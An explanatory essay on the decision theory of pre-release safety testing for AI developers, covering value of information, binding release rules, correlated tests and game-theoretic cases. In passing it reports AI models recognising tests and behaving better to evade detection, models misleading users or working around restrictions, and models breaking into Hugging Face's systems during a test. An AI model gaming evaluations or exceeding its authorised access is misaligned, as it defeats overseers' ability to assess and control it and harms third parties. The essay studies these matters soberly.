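# Can safety testing before release lower a developer's expected payoff?

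## The question and the developer's decision

Safety testing before release is the search for dangerous faults in a product before its maker offers it to the public. Car makers crash their own cars, drug companies run clinical trials, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) spend days or weeks trying to get a new model to do harm. Apart from the expense, testing does not lower the expected payoff of a developer whom nobody watches and who is free to decide what to do with the result. Such a developer can repair or hold back the product if the tests find a fault, and otherwise release it as planned. Testing could lower the payoff if other people react to the test, or if a rule takes the decision about release out of the developer's hands.

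The developer decides whether to test and then whether to release. Rivals may get to market first, buyers decide what the product is worth to them, and regulators and courts can block the product or punish its maker. These groups seldom have the developer's evidence, so they rely on what they can observe, which may be a published result, the developer's silence, a delayed launch or the launch itself.

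AI developers test mainly for dangerous capabilities, misbehaviour and weak safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report it issued on 1 September with its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, covers all three. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could help a person with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. It also looked for cases where the model misled users or worked around restrictions, and tried to break the safeguards against misuse. Anthropic considered its test of the model's ability to run covert influence campaigns inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated people.

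### Payoffs and probabilities

*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) describes a benchmark, SAFE, in which an AI model plays a professional who must either inspect the safety evidence on a system or deploy it at once. A successful deployment earns 100 points, a failure after launch loses 150, and cancelling earns 0. A developer's *expected payoff* is the sum of its gains and losses from each outcome, weighted by their probabilities. If a developer with these payoffs thinks its product is 90% likely to be safe, its expected payoff from releasing the product untested is 0.90 × 100 − 0.10 × 150 = 75 points. A real developer would have to account for sales, legal damages, reputation and its lead over competitors, and would be guessing at most of them.

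The 90% is the developer's *prior*, the probability it gives to "the product is safe" before a piece of evidence arrives. The probability it gives afterwards is the *posterior*. How far apart they lie depends on two properties of the test. The *detection rate* is the probability that an unsafe product fails, and the *false-alarm rate* is the probability that a safe product fails. Take a detection rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10, and imagine a thousand products like this one:

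| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| Unsafe | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 830 | 170 | 1,000 |

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, can be applied here by reading down a column. Of the 830 products that pass, 810 are safe, so a pass raises the probability of safety from 0.90 to 810/830, or about 0.976. Of the 170 that fail, 90 are safe, so a fail lowers it to 90/170, or about 0.53. A product that has failed a fairly good test is still slightly more likely to be safe than not, because safe products were nine times as common to begin with. Whether the developer should release it anyway depends on the payoffs. If a failure after release loses 150 points, releasing after a failed test is worth about −18 points, so the developer does better to cancel. If a failure lost only 50 points, release would be worth about +29.

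A single detection rate is a simplification. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) places the dangers of an AI system on a scale and gives each point a "test sensitivity", the rate at which testers detect danger of that degree. The system's estimated danger is the highest level that any test detects, so the estimate is a lower bound. If the sensitivity is a constant *k*, and the system's true danger exceeds some threshold by a distance *d*, the probability of detecting that it has crossed the threshold is 1 − e^(−*kd*). A detection rate of 0.80 requires *kd* to be about 1.6. For a system just over the threshold, the rate is close to zero, even if the tests perform well on more extreme cases. The model has no false alarms, because a test for danger above the system's true level never detects anything.

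The detection rate also falls when an AI model recognises a test and behaves better as a result. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam warned in an open statement, quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models in settings where the models believe nobody is watching. Suppose this halves the detection rate in the example, to 0.40. A pass now raises the probability of safety only to 0.93, and a fail lowers it only to 0.69. With the SAFE payoffs, release would follow either result, so the test could no longer change the developer's decision.

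### Three comparisons

People who ask whether safety testing raises a developer's expected payoff may be comparing different things. For the same product and the same test, testing can raise the payoff under one comparison and lower it under another.

One comparison is between testing and not testing while everyone else's beliefs stay fixed. A *secret test*, which others neither observe nor expect, comes closest to this in practice. With a detection rate of 0.80, the developer in the example releases after a pass and cancels after a fail, and its expected payoff is 0.81 × 100 − 0.02 × 150 = 78, compared with 75 without the test. Per thousand products, the test averts 80 failures that would lose 150 points each and wrongly stops 90 good launches that would earn 100 points each, for a net gain of 3,000 points. This gain of 3 points per product is the *value of information*, defined as the expected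 payoff with a test minus the expected payoff without it, before deducting the cost of the test. The value of information cannot be negative for a lone decision-maker who is free to ignore the result.

A test gives the developer the same information whether or not outsiders know about it. But when outsiders know whether the developer tests, its choice also affects their beliefs. Buyers may take testing as a sign that the company doubted its product or as a sign of care. If they suspect doubts and the gain from a successful launch falls from 100 points to 95, the developer's expected payoff with the test is about 74, one point less than if it had visibly not tested. Testing lowers the expected payoff whenever this gain falls below about 96.3. If buyers see testing as a sign of care and the gain rises to 105, the expected payoff is about 82.

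Buyers' beliefs cannot conflict with developers' behaviour for long, though, so the theory of such cases relies on *equilibrium*, a set of strategies and beliefs in which nobody gains by deviating and the beliefs fit the behaviour. In a market where buyers treat testing as a sign of trouble, developers confident in their products may avoid it, while those with serious doubts test because they need the information more. The buyers' suspicion is then correct, and no one has a reason to change course. A market with identical products and tests could instead have an equilibrium in which every developer tests routinely and buyers correctly draw no bad conclusion from it.

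A legal duty to test raises a separate question, because a developer without one may well test anyway. Suppose the test in the example costs 10 points, one of the inspection costs used in SAFE. The test is worth only 3 points to the developer, so without a duty it skips the test and keeps its payoff of 75. Under a duty it tests, and its payoff falls to 68. If the test cost 1 point, the developer would test voluntarily and the duty would not change its payoff. Some duties also include a *binding release rule*, a commitment or law that forbids release after a failed test whatever the developer then believes.

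The payoff also depends on whether other developers must test. If the law requires every developer to test, buyers can't infer anything from the fact that one of them did, but a careful developer also doesn't have to fear that testing will put it behind its competitors. OpenAI makes this second argument for common standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report on the company's proposals. Under such standards, companies could keep building more capable models without those that take more precautions being at a competitive disadvantage. A developer might therefore prefer a law that makes everyone test, even if it would lose by testing alone.

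Depending on its details, a duty to test can lead developers to test less. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes that developers wait a minimum number of days before they use a new model internally for anything but safety testing. annawang rejects a stricter version that would also stop developers from training the next version during the wait, partly because they would then submit fewer versions for testing.

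For now, developers are largely free to choose whether outsiders test their models. NPR reported in September 2026 that no law compelled AI companies to undergo third-party evaluation, and that the European Union's AI Act only recommends it. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) describes a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for mandatory tests of risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Evidence that a developer gained from voluntary testing does not show whether developers would gain under such a law, because those that volunteer are likely to be the ones that benefit from testing.

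### What a test can cost

Money is the easiest cost to measure. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes outside audits of AI companies at four levels of assurance, estimates that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at the lowest level and $1 million or more at the next. Audits at the top two levels, with continuous access to the company, could cost several million dollars a year. The paper presents these figures as loose guesses. Test materials can also be expensive. To responsibly build one harder test of hacking ability, the evaluation company EquiStamp would have to buy information about unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive told Axios that a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000 (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). These sums are small for a leading AI company, so a developer that hesitates to test probably has other concerns.

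Computing power is a more likely candidate, because the chips that run the tests could be doing other work. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models a laboratory that divides its computing among capability research, safety research and customers, so extra computing for safety has to come from capability research or customer service. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing used by the model runs it covers. Those runs include training as well as evaluation, so the figure doesn't measure release tests alone. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the company does not intend to bill customers for the extra computing, so the expense counts against OpenAI's own payoff.

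Testing also takes up skilled people's time. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, which reports on a Financial Times investigation, checking whether a model could help to make a biological weapon can require special datasets, extra training of the model and outside experts. The same article reports that OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4 but gave testers only days with its later model o3, and that people involved attributed the hurry to competition. In 2026 SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra before release, NPR found. According to a voluntary standard for evaluators, at least 20 are often necessary.

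In a close race, testing probably lowers a developer's expected payoff most by causing delay. Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and to improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended). Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei called this a very substantial delay when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A failed test did not cause this delay, but losing six weeks to a test would presumably harm a developer as much.

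Testing can also go wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test. Experts consulted for Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) estimated that OpenAI spent $4 million to $15 million on computing to investigate the breach.

These costs all arise even if nobody outside the developer reacts to the test. SAFE also includes a cost that depends on an outside reaction. In its "Extreme" condition, merely asking for the safety evidence may trigger a mandatory review and the cancellation of the project. A developer in that position could decline a test even if it had no other cost.

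### The developer's payoff and society's

A test that lowers the developer's expected payoff may still be well worth running for everyone else. In the example, the developer loses 150 points from a failure. Suppose each failure also does 600 points of harm to people who neither made nor bought the product, and the developer bears none of that harm. The expected combined payoff is then 75 − 0.10 × 600 = 15 without the test. With the test it is 78 − 0.02 × 600 = 66, or 56 after subtracting the 10 points spent on the test. Testing therefore raises the combined payoff by 41 points, even though it lowers the developer's own payoff by 7.

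The size of this gap depends on who bears the harm. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, observes in its essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that crash tests and clinical trials are used in industries where the main risk falls on the consumer. The maker also bears a good part of the harm, because injured customers sue and others stop buying. But a powerful AI model can endanger people who have never used it, for example if thieves steal it or if it acts on unintended goals inside the company, and METR points out that this can happen before any public release. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly argues that testing in ordinary research and development exposes the company to a delay or, at worst, the loss of its investment and some reputation, whereas testing in a race to build AI with general human-level abilities helps determine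 whether the result is a valuable asset or a catastrophe for all.

Courts can make a developer bear some of the harm it causes. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach, and that the state's attorney general accused the company of putting growth ahead of safety. A reputation for responsibility can also benefit a developer by helping it recruit. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that Anthropic has at times given up revenue and parts of its commercial lead for its mission, but also that many recruits chose the company for its responsible practices. Amodei has an obvious interest in saying this, but if it is true, the recruiting benefit offsets some of the apparent sacrifice and counts towards the developer's own payoff.

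Testing can also benefit a company more than it benefits society. If buyers reward a company for testing by moving their orders from an equally safe rival, the company's gain is the rival's loss, and society bears the cost of a test that made no product safer.

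## A test whose result nobody else sees

Decision theorists have proved that, apart from the cost of testing, a secret test cannot lower a developer's expected payoff as long as the developer can act on the result however it chooses. If the developer has promised not to release anything that fails, even a test that costs nothing can lower its expected payoff.

Suppose releasing a safe product earns 100 points, releasing an unsafe one loses 500, and cancelling earns nothing. With these payoffs, release is worthwhile only if the product is more than 83.3% likely to be safe. The test again has a detection rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10.

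A developer with a prior of 0.90 that its product is safe can expect 0.90 × 100 − 0.10 × 500 = 40 points from releasing it untested. If the developer tests, it releases after a pass and cancels after a fail, because a product that fails is only 53% likely to be safe. Its expected payoff is then 0.81 × 100 − 0.02 × 500 = 71 points, so the value of information is 31 points.

A developer that starts out 99% sure its product is safe has an expected payoff of 94 points if it releases without a test. A failed test would lower the probability of safety only to about 93%, which is still high enough to justify release. The developer would release the product whatever the result, so its expected payoff stays at 94.

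### Why free information cannot hurt

The proof is easiest to follow with each action's payoff split between the two possible test results. Each entry below is already multiplied by the probability of its result.

| Prior | Action | Test passes | Test fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | Release | 71 | −31 | 40 |
| 0.90 | Cancel | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99 | Release | 88.1 | 5.9 | 94 |
| 0.99 | Cancel | 0 | 0 | 0 |

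The test lets the developer choose the better entry in each column instead of having to choose one row for both. The resulting total can't be lower than the best single row's, because the developer can still choose that row in both columns.

The argument works for any number of actions and results. Let f(*a*, *r*) be the part of the expected payoff that comes from taking action *a* when the result is *r*. Without a test, the developer must choose one action for every result, so the best expected payoff is the maximum over *a* of the sum over *r* of f(*a*, *r*). With a test, the developer can choose an action for each result, so the best expected payoff is the sum over *r* of the maximum over *a* of f(*a*, *r*), which is never smaller.

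The statistician I. J. Good published this proof in 1967. According to *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024), he was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. Frank Ramsey had found a similar proof in the 1920s but did not publish it, and Leonard Savage included one in a 1954 book on the foundations of statistics. Savage explained that "the person is free to ignore the observation" (quoted in Wheeler, *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*).

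The theorem is about expected payoffs, so a developer can still be unlucky. With a prior of 0.90, it has a 9% chance of cancelling a safe product because of a false alarm. But before the test, it can't expect testing to leave it worse off.

Information has positive value only if some result would change what the developer does. In the example, this requires a prior between about 0.53 and 0.976. The developer would cancel even after a pass if the prior were lower, and would release even after a fail if it were higher. The test is worth most, about 58 points, at a prior of 0.833, where an untested release would just break even.

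### Noisy tests

Noise lowers the value of a test but can't make it negative. Suppose a careless clerk records one result in ten the wrong way round. The detection rate falls to 0.74 and the false-alarm rate rises to 0.18. With a prior of 0.90, the expected payoff drops from 71 to 60.8 points, still well above the 40 from not testing.

The mathematician David Blackwell used this idea to rank tests in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951). He called one experiment more informative than another if a decision-maker can do at least as well with it, whatever the decision and its payoffs. He proved that this holds whenever someone could imitate the second experiment by adding noise to the results of the first. No developer can therefore do better with the clerk's records than with the original results.

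Many pairs of tests have no such ranking. Suppose a stricter test catches 95% of unsafe products but also fails 30% of safe ones. At a prior of 0.90 it gives a payoff of 60.5, compared with 71 for the original test. At a prior of 0.60 it gives 32, compared with 14 for the original. A pass on the stricter test is stronger evidence of safety, which a doubtful developer needs before it will release. A more confident developer gets more from the original test, because a fail on it is stronger evidence of danger and it stops fewer safe products. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) showed that when the only question is whether a product is safe or unsafe, the comparison depends entirely on false alarms and misses.

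*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same reasoning to red-teaming, in which testers try to make an AI model do harm. A single attempt can provide a lot of evidence about whether a model is safe if the method succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, but it provides none if the method succeeds against 90% of both. The success rate that testers usually report does not distinguish between these cases.

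### The premises of the proof

Good's proof assumes that the developer has a single, definite probability for each possibility. A 2008 paper by Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld examines what happens without this assumption. Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* quotes their statement that Bayesian decision theory with "a single countably-additive proper prior" is the only theory of rational choice they know of that never requires or permits paying to avoid free data. The conditions "countably-additive" and "proper" matter only when there are infinitely many possibilities, so they make no difference to a developer whose product is either safe or unsafe. The condition "single" does matter, because a developer may not be able to settle on one probability.

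Suppose a developer is 90% sure that its product is safe, which makes release worth 40 points. It is offered a free measurement that comes out high or low with equal probability, but it doesn't know whether a high reading is a good sign. The probability of safety after a high reading could be anything from 80% to 100%, and the probabilities after the two readings must average 90%. After either reading, then, the probability may be only 80%, in which case release would lose 20 points. If the developer judges every action by its worst case, it will cancel whichever reading it gets, so it would do better to refuse the measurement.

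Statisticians call this widening of a probability *dilation*. In an example that Wheeler takes from Seidenfeld, seeing a fair coin toss widens the probability of an event from exactly 0.5 to anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9. A cautious bettor who sees the toss then gives up half a euro to get out of a bet that had looked fair. *When Ignorance is Bliss* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2004) describes a case in which someone who follows a worst-case rule does much better by ignoring an observation than by using it.

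Decision theorists disagree about what follows. Wheeler concludes that Good's principle has a much narrower scope than most people think. Others, according to Neth, reject theories because they allow an agent to refuse free information. But vague beliefs alone do not make a developer refuse an ordinary safety test. For example, if its prior could be anything from 0.86 to 0.99 but it knows the test's error rates, its worst-case payoff is 16 points without the test and 63 with it.

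A developer must also expect to respond sensibly to the result. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, points out that Good's decision-maker is certain of doing so. Neth argues that people have good reason to doubt this about themselves, and gives the example of Ann, who may watch one toss of a possibly biased coin before she bets on the next. If she interprets the toss correctly, her best bet is worth 1/3 of a dollar on average. If she overreacts to it, she will choose a reckless bet with an expected loss of $2. She can also play safe without watching, which is worth nothing. Ann should not watch the toss if she thinks her chance of overreacting is more than 1/7.

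The developer with a prior of 0.99 is in a similar position. It should release even after a failed test, but its managers might panic and cancel. If the probability of panic is ε, testing reduces its expected payoff by 5.9ε points, with no offsetting gain.

The test must also not change the product or the developer's options. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure, which uses it up. OpenAI's test that ended in a break-in at Hugging Face is a more serious example, because the test itself caused a loss that could not be undone by using the result.

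The last condition is that nobody else reacts, which a secret test ensures. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2015) explains that extra information can hurt the player who receives it when other players know about it.

### When a test is worth its cost

Let *p* be the prior, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, and let *G* be the gain from releasing a safe product and *L* the loss from releasing an unsafe one. A developer that would otherwise release the product should test if

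(1 − *p*) × *d* × *L* − *p* × *f* × *G* > *c*,

where *c* is the cost of the test. The first term is the expected loss that the test prevents, and the second is the expected gain that it throws away through false alarms. At a prior of 0.90 they come to 40 and 9, so the developer should pay anything up to 31 points.

A developer that would otherwise cancel has a different reason to test, because a pass might justify a release. It should test if *p*(1 − *f*)*G* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*L* is greater than *c*. If the test costs 10 points, it is worth running for a narrower range of priors, from about 0.58 to 0.95.

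The calculation changes slightly if delay reduces the gain from a successful launch. At a prior of 0.90, the developer would still gain from testing unless the delay took away more than 38 of the 100 points, which could well happen in a close race.

AI models given a similar choice respond to cost, though not quite as the formula recommends. All four models in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* always inspected the evidence when doing so was free and created no obligations. When inspection cost 60 points, the rate fell to between 18% and 72%, depending on the model. In that benchmark, an inspection that finds every fatal fault is worth 15 points if a fault is 10% likely and 105 if it is 70% likely, so a 60-point inspection is worthwhile only in the second case. Yet across the whole benchmark, raising the stated probability from 10% to 70% changed the inspection rate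 by at most 21 percentage points. The severity of the possible fault mattered much more, even though it did not affect the points at stake.

A test can also be too small to be worth much. Kaur considers a benchmark of 520 prompts, used to decide whether a model gives a harmful response once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000. If none of the 520 responses is harmful, the odds of the higher rate fall by less than a quarter. Suppose the developer in the example considers the higher rate unsafe and the lower one safe. A clean result lowers the probability that the product is unsafe from 10% to about 8%, and one harmful response raises it to about 15%. The developer would release in both cases. Only two or more harmful responses would stop the release, and because that is unlikely, the benchmark is worth only about 2 points.

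Common faults are much easier to test for. Kaur calculates that if the higher rate is 1 in 100, 458 clean responses would reduce the odds tenfold. For harms rarer than about 1 in 70,000, even 100,000 prompts would not halve the odds.

So far, the developer could only release or cancel a product that failed the test. Many tests also show what to repair. Suppose a failure points to the likely fault, and the developer can fix it for 20 points without doing any other damage. If the repair always works, a product that fails is worth 80 points instead of nothing. With a prior of 0.90, 17% of products fail, so the expected payoff rises by 13.6 points, from 71 to 84.6. If the repair works only 90% of the time, the expected payoff is 79.8. Below a success rate of about 72%, the developer does better to cancel a product that fails.

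Repair can make a test useful even to a very confident developer. A developer with a prior of 0.99 gained nothing from a plain pass or fail, but a test that leads to a reliable repair raises its payoff from 94 to 96.7. This may be the main reason confident developers test at all.

### A rule against releasing failed products

Under a binding release rule, the developer can no longer ignore a failed test. With a prior of 0.90, this makes no difference, because the developer would have cancelled after a failed test anyway. With a prior of 0.99, the developer has to cancel products it would rather release. Those launches would have earned 9.9 points from safe products and lost 4 from unsafe ones, so the rule lowers the developer's expected payoff by 5.9 points, from 94 to 88.1.

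The formula for the value of a test still applies under a binding rule, but the value can now be negative. A free test lowers the payoff whenever *p* × *f* × *G* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *d* × *L*. In the example, this happens when the developer's prior is above 40/41, or about 0.976. Developers with priors above this threshold are the same ones who would ignore a failed test if they could.

If the rule applies only to tested products, a developer with such a prior will prefer not to test. A developer that must test but can choose how will look for a test with few false alarms, or one that hardly ever fails anything. The rule lowers the developer's payoff less if it allows a failed product to be repaired and then released. With the reliable 20-point repair, the confident developer's payoff is 96.7 with or without the rule.

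*When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026) presents a strict rule for deciding when an AI system should hand over a piece of code, with a limit of 10% on the release of code for tasks the system could not solve. In the trial, the rule released no code for those tasks, but it also withheld the output on 23% of the tasks the system could solve. As the paper notes, a rule that never released anything would also have met the limit.

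### Several tests and one veto

Developers usually run more than one test. If any failure blocks release, each added test makes it more likely that an unsafe product is caught, but also that a safe one fails by accident. When the errors are independent, a safe product passes *n* tests with probability 0.9^*n*. The table assumes a prior of 0.90 and free tests. Its last column is for a developer that sees the same test results but can weigh them as it likes.

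| Tests | Safe products with a failure | Unsafe products with a failure | Payoff if any failure blocks release | Payoff if free to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 10% | 80% | 71 | 71 |
| 2 | 19% | 96% | 70.9 | 71.1 |
| 3 | 27.1% | 99.2% | 65.2 | 82.3 |
| 8 | 57% | over 99.9% | 38.7 | 89.0 |

Under the veto, the second test prevents 8 points of losses and 8.1 points of gains. The third prevents only 1.6 points of losses, because few unsafe products are left to catch, but it prevents another 7.3 points of gains. With eight tests, the developer is worse off than with no tests.

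The extra tests do contain useful information. Blackwell's theorem on combined experiments implies that two independent tests are at least as informative as one. A developer that is free to decide can release a product that fails one test out of three and cancel one that fails two. This raises its payoff to 82.3, and with eight tests the payoff comes close to the 90 points that a perfect test would give. The confident developer with a prior of 0.99 also benefits from a second test. It ignores a single failure but cancels after two, which raises its payoff from 94 to 96.2.

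A binding rule doesn't have to block release whenever a single test fails. If it blocked release only after two failures out of three, the developer with a prior of 0.90 would lose nothing by accepting it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), which describes how a developer might argue that its safeguards are adequate, warns that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening AI companies unnecessarily. A long list of tests can have this effect even if each test is reasonable.

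#### When the tests make the same mistakes

In practice, tests often share their errors. Three tests that always gave the same result would be no more useful than one, and the payoff would be 71 with or without a veto. If they instead all give the same result half the time and are otherwise independent, the payoff under the veto is 68.1. This is higher than the 65.2 with independent errors because false alarms accumulate more slowly. But a developer that is free to decide gets 76.6 instead of 82.3, since it learns less from the extra tests.

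The payoff also depends on which errors the tests share. An AI model that recognises when it is being tested may behave well in every test, so the tests all miss the same fault while their false alarms remain independent. The veto then gives a payoff of only 55.6. If the tests share their false alarms, perhaps because they all use the same oversensitive grader, but miss faults independently, the payoff is 80.6.

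AI graders often make the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine AI judges provided about as much evidence as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Using different models helps only to a degree. The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and their shared errors could not be explained simply by model family, prompt style or training seed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more between models from the same developer, and also between more accurate models.

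A developer that treats correlated tests as independent will put too much trust in a run of passes. If the prior probability that the product is safe is 0.90, three passes from independent tests would leave a 0.12% chance that it is unsafe. If the tests always agree, the chance is 2.4%, or about 20 times as high.

### Why a developer might accept a binding rule

A developer might want to bind itself if it doubts its own future judgement. Managers who have spent months on a product may be tempted to release it even after a failure that should stop them. With a prior of 0.90, a binding release rule saves 31 points per tested product whenever they would give in to this temptation. Neth compares Ann to Odysseus, who also expected to lose his judgement. He had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without being able to steer towards them. The release rule similarly lets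 the developer learn the test result but not act on it recklessly.

Whether the developer benefits from this rule depends on how often it expects to make the wrong decision without it. Suppose half its products have a prior of 0.90 and half a prior of 0.99, and it must adopt one rule for all of them. The rule lowers its expected payoff by 5.9 points on each of the safer products. On each of the riskier ones, it raises the expected payoff by 31 points multiplied by the probability that the managers would otherwise release after a failure. The rule therefore raises the developer's expected payoff overall if that probability is above 19%.

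Overconfidence is another reason. A developer may believe that its products are 99% likely to be safe when only 90% of them are. Without the rule, it will release every product regardless of the test result and average 40 points. The rule raises that average to 71, even though the developer expects the rule to lower its payoff.

A developer may also accept the rule, or have to accept it, for the sake of other people. At a prior of 0.99, releasing products that fail the test is worth 5.9 points to the developer per product tested, but 0.8% of all products are both unsafe and caught by the test. If each unsafe release also did more than about 740 points of harm to others, cancelling would be better overall. A developer that gave this harm its full weight would cancel without any rule. A regulator usually can't tell whether a developer's prior is really 0.99 or whether the developer takes the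 harm into account, but it can more easily check whether the product failed.

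## Tests that others know about, and results that everyone sees

Free information can lower a developer's payoff if others know the developer has it, because they may then act differently. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2021), in *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games*, illustrate this with a card game from Bassan, Gossner and colleagues' *Positive value of information in games* (2003). A card is equally likely to be red or black. One player guesses the colour aloud, then a second player guesses. If they name the same colour, each gets $2, even if both are wrong. If they name different colours, whoever is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing.

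When neither player has seen the card, the second does best to name the opposite colour to the first, so each can expect $3. When both have seen it, both name the true colour and each gets $2, so they are both worse off than if neither had looked.

Now suppose that only the first player looks at the card. If the second player doesn't know this, they will name the opposite colour as before, and the first player's payoff will rise from $3 to $6. If the second player does know, they will copy the first player's guess without seeing the card, and each will get only $2. The first player can't recover the lost dollar by ignoring the card and guessing at random, because the second player would still copy the guess.

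### Neyman's argument

Neyman (1991) argues in *The positive value of information* that examples like this compare two different games. When the first player looks openly, the second player's information changes too, because they learn that the first is informed. Lehrer and Rosenberg (2003) summarise the point in *Information and Its Value in Zero-Sum Repeated Games* by saying that a player might prefer not to receive information because the others would know about it.

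Neyman isolates the effect of the information itself by placing both situations, with and without the information, in a single larger game. The other players cannot tell which situation they are in, so they must behave the same way in both. The player who receives the information can ignore it and do as well as before. Neyman proves that a player whose information improves while everyone else's stays the same cannot be worse off in equilibrium.

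In the card game, suppose the first player has looked with probability λ and otherwise guesses at random. The second player knows λ but not whether the first player has looked. Copying earns the second player $2. Naming the opposite colour earns $6 if the first player is wrong, which happens with probability (1 − λ)/2. Its average payoff is therefore 3(1 − λ) dollars, so the second player copies if λ is above 1/3.

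| Probability that the first player has looked | Second player's reply | First player's payoff after looking | First player's payoff without looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Opposite colour | $6 | $3 |
| Above 1/3 | Same colour | $2 | $2 |

For any given level of suspicion, looking at the card does not hurt the player. But suspicion lowers the player's payoff, even if the player has not looked. A developer that could run a hidden test is in a similar position. It loses nothing by running the test if others already expect it to, but it might do better if it could convince them that it never tests. If others can see whether it tests, Neyman's result does not rule out a loss from testing, because the decision to test changes their information as well as the developer's.

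Information about a rival can hurt in the same way. Bertschinger and colleagues use the example of two manufacturers choosing how much to produce. Suppose the price is 12 minus their total output, and production costs nothing. If they choose simultaneously, each makes 4 units and earns 16. If one chooses first and the other sees its choice, the leader makes 6 units and earns 18, and the follower's best reply is to make 3 and earn 9. The follower would like to commit to making 4 units regardless of what it sees. But once the leader has made 6, a fourth unit would reduce the follower's profit from 9 to 8, so the leader has no reason to believe such a commitment.

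This result is sensitive to noise. Bertschinger and colleagues cite the economist Kyle Bagwell's finding that even a slight chance of misreading the leader's choice removes the leader's advantage, as long as neither player randomises. A follower that is certain the leader has made 6 units will dismiss any other observation as an error. The leader could then gain by cutting its output, because the follower's output wouldn't change. The only equilibrium without randomising is for each to make 4 units. There are also equilibria with randomised choices, and in those the leader's advantage need not disappear so abruptly.

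### When information helps everyone

Bassan and colleagues identify a class of games in which more information is good for all players. In these games, one outcome is at least as good for every player as any other outcome they could reach with the information. That outcome is an equilibrium, and no player can do better in any equilibrium with less information. A developer and a regulator with exactly the same payoffs would satisfy this condition.

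The card game does not meet this condition, because the best outcome for one player leaves the other with nothing. Bassan and colleagues also show that the condition is hard to relax. For any set of possible payoffs that forces a trade-off between players' gains, they can construct a game in which someone prefers an equilibrium with less information.

Lehrer and Rosenberg note that learning more also cannot lower a player's own equilibrium payoff in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. But competition between developers is rarely zero-sum. Two companies may compete for the same customers, yet an accident at one could reduce sales at both.

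Bertschinger and colleagues prove more generally that in almost any game, some small change to the information that players receive gives a player less information but a higher payoff. This result depends on measuring the amount of information with a single number, such as mutual information (the average amount by which a test reduces uncertainty, in bits), so it doesn't contradict Blackwell's theorem.

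A test can be worth more than another even if it provides fewer bits. At a prior of 0.60, the stricter test from the previous section is worth more than the original, although it provides about 0.35 bits, compared with 0.39 for the original. Blackwell's theorem does not apply because the stricter test is not a noisier copy of the original.

Bertschinger and colleagues also give conditions under which less information can benefit every player. The game must allow some small change that benefits everyone, which rules out zero-sum games. Such changes are common when the game has more adjustable features than players. In simulations of a leader and a follower, they found cases where both players preferred a noisier signal. These results show that a beneficial loss of information usually exists, but they do not imply that cutting an ordinary safety test would be one.

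### Public news and insurance

A public test can also lower a developer's payoff by preventing it from sharing a risk. Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect, after an early example in Hirshleifer's *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971).

Suppose a developer has wealth of 100 and a 10% chance of losing 64 of it to claims over a faulty product. It dislikes risk, and its payoff is the square root of its wealth. An insurer will cover the loss for 6.4, the expected claim. The developer then has 93.6 for certain, for a payoff of √93.6, or about 9.675.

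Now suppose a perfectly accurate public test takes place before the developer can buy insurance. If the test shows that the loss is coming, insurers will charge the full 64 to cover it; if not, the developer has nothing to insure. So its expected payoff before the test is 0.9 × √100 + 0.1 × √36 = 9.6, the same as if insurance did not exist. The developer would give up as much as 1.44 of its wealth to prevent the test.

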